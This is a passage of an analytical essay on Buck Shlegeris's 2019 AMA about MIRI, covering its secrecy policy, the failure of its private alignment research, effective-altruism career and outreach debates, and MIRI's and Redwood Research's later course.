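He was right to feel awkward. MIRI was hiring about five engineers a year, and anyone who took a Haskell job in order to join was betting on research they could not examine and on the project lasting until they were ready. Thirteen months after the AMA, MIRI announced that the main project had largely failed. People who followed the advice would still have become better programmers, so the gamble was reasonable for those who wanted to write Haskell anyway, but not for those who would do it only for MIRI.

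### People who turned the work down

Another reader asked why good people get close to AI alignment and then do something else. Shlegeris said that the people he would have liked at MIRI most often chose other important work, such as reducing a different existential risk. He then described four people, all of them more technically able than himself in his opinion, who had recently passed up important technical work on existential risk for jobs or study outside EA:

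- One had a comfortable, highly paid job and thought it would be too inconvenient to move, although the new job would also have paid very well.
- One thought AGI was fairly unlikely within 30 years and took a job that sounded more fun and suited their skills better. They might come back to the field in a few years.
- One was halfway through a PhD and did not want to leave.
- One was not sure that the unusual beliefs of effective altruists were reasonable, and did not feel morally compelled to give up a lucrative job for them.

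He sympathised with all of them except the one who found moving inconvenient.

According to Shlegeris, none of the four people listed turned the work down because it was secret. But people who disliked secrecy may never have got far enough for him to hear their objections. Two of the four doubted the case for urgent work on AI. He could discuss such doubts with people he met, but a thorough public defence of MIRI's approach might have reached others who shared them.

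### Students and amateurs

The organiser of an EA group near San Francisco asked what to tell fairly good machine learning students who wanted to work on safety. Shlegeris was not sure they should try it yet. Most of the safety research he had seen from such students missed the core difficulties, and he thought they might do better to become really good at machine learning first. Otherwise he had little to add to the organiser's usual advice to listen to a podcast or apply to AIRCS. One member of the group had followed this advice and joined OpenAI's safety team.

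Someone replied that a few ordinary research topics are already valuable for safety, especially interpretability, even if the student has no plan for applying it. This fits well with Shlegeris's views, since in another answer he had listed interpretability as one of the components that could together solve the alignment problem. A student who specialised in it would therefore be learning machine learning while working on a core difficulty.

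More people wanted to enter the field than it could supervise, and a reader asked whether experienced researchers should do more to help amateurs and independent researchers. Shlegeris thought experienced researchers would usually achieve more by doing their own research, because they were far more productive than other people. He also thought the field could be choosy about whom it helped, because enough very talented mathematicians and programmers became interested each year. If he had ten times as many top researchers and could use them only for mentoring, he would have them hold weekly calls with PhD students and run more workshops.

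More than 170 people applied for 30 places on a summer programme that MIRI ran with CFAR in 2018, up from 50 applications for 20 places the year before. But having many applicants doesn't show that the field can tell early on which of them will become good researchers. Shlegeris said that his own judgement used to be mediocre and that it improved a lot when he spent time around people with better judgement, at MIRI and before it. Some of the amateurs he would leave to themselves might improve in the same way, and an experienced researcher who helped one of them become productive could easily make up the time spent helping.

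### The road trip and "EA residencies"

Shlegeris was much keener on talking with newcomers than on supervising their research. Earlier in 2019 he led a group of effective altruists on a five-day trip along the US East Coast. They visited student groups and went to meetups for readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. They wanted to find promising people and get them more involved, and to encourage others who already agreed with effective altruism but were busy with a doctorate or an ordinary technology job.

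In *"EA residencies" as an outreach activity*, Shlegeris (2019) wrote that he thought meeting in person was worth the effort because many of the best arguments about EA topics were not written down clearly anywhere. The short versions people hear may justify taking an idea seriously, but they have gaps, and he admitted that he sometimes expected them to persuade people anyway. When smart people rejected one of his unusual beliefs, they had often noticed something true that the short version did not address. An essay answering every such objection would be impossibly long, but in conversation he could answer the one that mattered to that person.

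The trip had been too rushed, because the group spent less than 24 hours in each city and missed anyone who was busy that day. A Yale organiser commented that most of the visitors had to leave after about an hour. Shlegeris proposed residencies, in which someone from an EA organisation would live in another city for perhaps a month, do their usual job by day and meet people in the evenings. The visitor could choose the best 20 hours out of ten days instead of fitting everything into one visit, and could return to a place to meet people their first contacts had recommended.

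Neel Nanda, a Cambridge student whom Shlegeris quoted in the post, worried that such visitors might seem patronising, arrogant or just weird, particularly if they brought San Francisco Bay Area manners to Britain. The Yale organiser shared this worry and said some members had already had bad experiences with Bay Area visitors. Members who had never met a professional effective altruist might also assume one visitor spoke for the whole movement. Shlegeris agreed that visitors should make clear they represented only themselves.

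He said that his impressions mostly matched his predictions, but he gave little other evidence that the trip had worked and did not report how many people changed their plans afterwards. Others later used the name for something more intensive. *Penn EA residency takeaways* (2021) describes one or two people moving to a university at the start of the year, building up its EA group as a full-time job, and handing it over to students. It calls the residency at the University of Pennsylvania a success, but says that others that autumn had gone less well. The Penn result is weak evidence about Shlegeris's version, in which the visitor kept a normal job and had only the evenings free.

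### People who feel they are not talented enough

One of the first questioners in the AMA noticed how often Shlegeris described people as smart or dumb. The questioner liked the idea of bringing smart people together, but felt sad and left out because they probably weren't one of those people. They asked what he thought about the anxiety over talent and status in EA.

Shlegeris thought the movement needed simple messages, such as telling talented graduates to do a certain kind of work, and that these hurt people who tried and did not succeed. He said he felt "really sad about it" and had no solution, but had the utmost respect for anyone who was trying their best to do the right thing. When the questioner asked which roles such people could fill, he suggested improving local EA groups, which he thought many different people could do well.

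His own recruiting also guaranteed a lot of rejections, because he had urged every engineer in the movement to consider applying for jobs that went to about five people a year. The broad appeal made sense for MIRI because good candidates often did not realise they were good. He told readers that there was "great honor" in applying for jobs and not getting them, and offered to tell people by email whether they had a chance before they spent time on an application.

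The most popular answer came from a reader called Aidan, who wrote about 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to effective altruists. Its nine "priority paths" were among the most competitive careers in the world, and Aidan guessed that 99% of people had little or no chance in any of them. He became happier once he stopped expecting the organisation to tell him what to do. He advised readers to start with the careers they could plausibly enter and pick the most valuable, such as helping an ordinary grantmaker give more effectively. He added that a job at the world's 500th most effective charity would still do a great deal of good.

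Brenton, who worked at 80,000 Hours, agreed that people needed to do a lot of independent thinking. He said the paths were broader than Aidan supposed, since they included graduate school and junior jobs that prepare people for the top positions. But he conceded that readers focus on a concrete list of the best options and overlook the more general advice around it, and that 80,000 Hours had not found a good way to prevent this.

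Another commenter compared the movement to a football team made up of star strikers and people who want to be star strikers, which would lose to a team with a proper defence. A reader replied with a rough model: if extra skill matters more in a striker than in a midfielder, and nobody knows in advance who is gifted, a club may do best to train 80% of its players as strikers, even though most will never play there. The same reasoning could justify career advice that is good for the movement but discouraging for most people who follow it. Someone else objected that people who set out to be strikers tend to have a different temperament, so a club that recruited mainly from them might not play well together.

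## How the programme ended and how the answers compare

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

Two weeks after the AMA, in MIRI's December 2019 fundraising appeal, Soares reported "a sense of steady progress" in the private research. To convey what this was like, he described how researchers might notice that order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. Parts of different frameworks would then turn out to be the same, and the frameworks would become simpler. He was disappointed that so much of the year had gone into this work, but he still expected it to lead to exciting results on central alignment problems "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

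A year later, MIRI (2020) announced that it was turning away from the 2017 research directions. Soares wrote that the search for an alternative to gradient descent, the private project he had been most excited about, had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

Soares could not tell whether the programme had failed because MIRI carried out the work badly, because the subject was very hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. If the execution was at fault, another team could try the same idea and succeed, but there would be no reason to try it again if the theory was wrong. The announcement included no code, no results and no account of what the team had tried, so outsiders could not use it to tell which explanation was right.

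He was clearer about why he had stopped. The work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was, so he preferred to drop it and look for a project with a real chance of being ready in time. MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic about most alignment proposals from elsewhere, and expected that their next project would not look like the popular ones either.

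### What stopped and what continued

Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind the failed project, and some staff tried to rescue it. Others moved on to different experiments. Some left because MIRI was moving away from the kind of work that suited them. MIRI did not say how many people were in each group.

Agent foundations research continued. MIRI named two pieces of public work from 2020 as the most interesting. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming from the start where it ends and its environment begins. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's model of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. Hubinger also continued to publish on aligning systems built with ordinary machine learning. But most of MIRI's other research was private too,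 so the secrecy policy stayed in place after the project it had mainly protected ended.

MIRI spent about $7.7 million in 2020, more than in any other year from 2019 to 2023, according to a later update by MIRI. It had planned to spend $6.8 million, and most of the excess went on pandemic-related expenses, including moving staff from Berkeley to more rural places. By December it had received roughly $6.4 million, made up of $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. MIRI called its funding situation "good" and did not hold a winter fundraiser, preferring to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors before asking them for money.

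### MIRI's later course

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Soares held long written debates with researchers outside MIRI, including Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. MIRI published them as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* and invited readers to ask the participants questions when the series ended in early 2022.

A MIRI employee described the mood after the failure as "discouraged". Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their past alignment research had failed, and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves. The employee, who had not checked these remarks with them, said that MIRI was now trying to share much more of its thinking. MIRI was less sure which path would work, so it saw more value in helping other people think clearly. Writing also took less time away from research, because the two leaders no longer had a project they wanted to focus on. This greatly weakened one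 of the arguments Soares had made for secrecy in 2018, that explaining research slows it down.

MIRI also released a 2017 draft by Yudkowsky almost unedited, after staff had repeatedly failed to revise it to their satisfaction. Bensinger had described this difficulty in the AMA when a reader asked for the promised account of what an adequate AGI project would need.

Soares did return to research for a time. Thomas Kwa worked with him at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023 and described the project in a public dialogue, *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept and Kwa, 2023). Kwa thought the project had produced too few concrete problems to work on, so the team got very little feedback on whether it was making progress. He put this down to the team's inexperience, Soares's research methods and difficulty communicating with Soares. Soares added his own context. This was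 a different project with different people, so it is only weak evidence that execution was also the problem with the earlier one.

In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy. It now wanted to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and to explain the danger to a wide audience. Research was its third objective, which it expected to be a lower priority than the other two. Most commenters on the announcement welcomed the change, but one predicted that MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would only discourage people from technical research.

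By late 2024 MIRI believed that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. It had new teams for communications and for technical work on governance, and about $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI staff also wrote a shorter introduction, *The Problem*. Bayesian Investor called it "mostly good" in *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025).

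### Shlegeris after MIRI

Shlegeris has worked at Redwood Research since mid-2021 and is now its chief executive, according to his staff page there, *Buck Shlegeris*. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to reduce the risks from misaligned AI, mostly by experimenting on existing kinds of models.

His later remarks suggest that he had come to prefer a different kind of research. In a 2022 interview, Greenberg and Shlegeris, *Taking pleasure in being wrong*, he said that Redwood often worked on techniques that someone competent would surely get working eventually, which he found more satisfying than "trying to solve a problem that might be impossible". He did not name MIRI, but its search for a replacement for gradient descent fits that description.

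Shlegeris was more direct in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that Redwood published in January 2026. As the two recalled how little AI safety research there was when Redwood began, Shlegeris said that MIRI had by then "kind of given up on" the big project he had worked on there. He did not explain what the project was or why it failed.

He also said that Redwood at first adopted "the MIRI attitude" that safety research should aim at methods that would still work on AI far more capable than people. He now thinks this is the wrong way to choose research. He would rather focus on systems powerful enough to automate AI research but not wildly superhuman, because he thinks the risk depends heavily on what people do at that stage. He was unsure whether to call the earlier approach a mistake, since AGI looked further away at the time.

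### How his answers held up

**Outside criticism.** Shlegeris had argued in the AMA that losing outside critics would do MIRI little harm, because they rarely changed its strategy. MIRI changed its strategy a year later, and Soares credited nobody outside MIRI for the change. MIRI thought that living and working in small rural groups during the pandemic had given its researchers quicker feedback and made them more ready to change direction. It named the move away from the 2017 research as the biggest example of such a change. This is some evidence for Shlegeris's view, since the staff noticed the problem without much help from outsiders.

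Whether critics could have helped MIRI notice the problem sooner depends on why the project failed. If the theory was flawed, an outside mathematician might have found the flaw in 2018 had MIRI published the theory. Outsiders could have helped less if the problem was how the team worked day to day. If the subject was too hard, they could at most have persuaded MIRI to stop earlier.

A later experience at Redwood complicates Shlegeris's argument. He and Greenblatt recalled that Redwood's first paper on its machine-learning experiments made the results sound better than they were. People complained, "most helpfully, Holden" (Karnofsky), and Redwood published an apology and a more careful description. In the AMA, Shlegeris had cited Karnofsky for the view that useful criticism comes from a few people who follow the work closely. Karnofsky's help fits that view, but he was responding to a published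 paper.

**Donors.** In 2019 Shlegeris said he had expected secrecy to drive away more donors than it seemed to have. The large donors stayed, and MIRI received millions of dollars in 2020 while most of its work was private. It held no fundraiser in the next four years, partly because it cut back its research and needed less money. Open Philanthropy alone gave more than two thirds of the 2020 total, so the figures mostly show that one funder was willing to continue and are little evidence about ordinary donors. In 2024 MIRI had doubts about its future funding for a different reason. It did not know whether people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for communications and policy.

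**Learning Haskell.** Shlegeris had suggested that an engineer might take a Haskell job for a few years in the hope of joining MIRI later. Anyone who started in late 2019 would have been in the first or second year of the job when the project lost its leaders' support. The discouraged MIRI employee later said that MIRI mainly wanted people with new ideas about alignment, or executives who could run large projects on their own, and told others who wanted to work on alignment to consider Redwood, which was "much more hungry for engineers". So the advice did not work as a way into MIRI, though it is unclear whether anyone followed it.

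His broader advice to become an exceptional engineer has held up better. Shlegeris used to think machine learning depended on mysterious intuitions about how to adjust a neural network, but by his 2022 interview with Greenberg he had come to see it as mostly a difficult engineering problem. He was therefore more willing to hire people with little experience, as long as they were very good at programming. A Haskell programmer with strong general skills could have been useful at Redwood, but years spent mastering the unusual abstractions in MIRI's code would probably have helped much less.

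**Working apart.** Shlegeris had thought research groups might separate for a while and come back in five years with clearer ideas. MIRI and its critics were debating in public two years later, but MIRI had no successful result from its private work to present. In the discussion that closed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a reader quoted Ngo's conclusion that more debate with Yudkowsky would probably run into the same underlying disagreements. Ngo suggested trying to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to reconstruct his conclusions. Soares complained that optimists almost never described even one hopeful future in concrete detail, which makes it easy to combine assumptions that cannot all be true. Shah, responding to a similar criticism, said he had given a fairly concrete answer whenever anyone asked for one.

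The problem still existed at the time of the Redwood podcast, more than five years after the AMA. Greenblatt wished the field had a textbook, or at least common knowledge of what people disagreed about. He and Shlegeris guessed a couple of dozen people understood the issues well enough to discuss them properly.

This counts against the hope that groups working separately would produce something that persuades the others. But openness might not have settled the argument either, because MIRI's leaders and Christiano had already spent many hours discussing it privately. They disagreed largely about what future AI systems will be like, and publishing MIRI's code might have done little to resolve that.

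In 2019, Shlegeris said he was betting that alignment would be really important within a couple of decades and that MIRI's approaches were the right ones to work on. The first bet looks much stronger now, because AI has advanced quickly and governments discuss risks that few officials took seriously in 2019. But more than ten years of that period remain, and rapid progress in AI does not by itself show how hard alignment will be.

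He lost the bet on MIRI's main approach, at least in the judgement of the people who led it. The two bets also conflicted, because the more urgent the problem was, the worse MIRI's approach looked. Research that tries to replace the foundations of AI needs a lot of time, and Soares gave up partly because he thought too little was left.

### Whether secrecy was to blame, and whether the choice was bad

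MIRI's main private project failed, but not necessarily because it was private. MIRI's leaders were almost as disappointed with research they had published. According to the MIRI employee, Yudkowsky and Soares were not focusing on any of MIRI's ongoing projects, because all of them were moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. They also doubted most of the public work done elsewhere. If nearly all alignment research fails by their standard, one more failure is little evidence about the effect of secrecy.

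Secrecy did limit what others could learn from the failure. Anyone can use Cartesian frames or build on logical induction, whatever MIRI's leaders now think of their prospects. Published ideas can also help people their authors didn't have in mind. Shlegeris had already spent years at MIRI, but he told Greenblatt that reading Christiano's old blog posts was a big part of how he got up to speed on AI safety after mid-2021. Greenblatt thought they had learned more from talking to people. An outsider who wants to try MIRI's abandoned approach has much less to start from and may repeat its mistakes.

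The outcome is also only weak evidence that Shlegeris chose badly when he joined. Suppose someone in 2019 thought the project's chance of success was equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The project would fail 90% of the time in the first case and 99% of the time in the second, so its failure should move this person only from 50–50 to about 52–48 in favour of the lower estimate. Soares had warned in 2018 that many attempts at new foundations would be doomed. A 10% chance of solving such an important problem could easily justify a few years of a programmer's time.

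The failure counts more against anyone who had expected success. Someone undecided between a 60% and a 1% chance of success would, after the same failure, favour the lower figure by about 71 to 29. In December 2019 MIRI told donors that it "seems likely but far from guaranteed" that things would go well over the next few years, and Soares expected exciting results soon. He could see all the private work, and he lost hope in it within a year. His main evidence of progress had been that he and his colleagues felt less confused each week. They may have been less confused, but that was a poor guide to whether the project would succeed.
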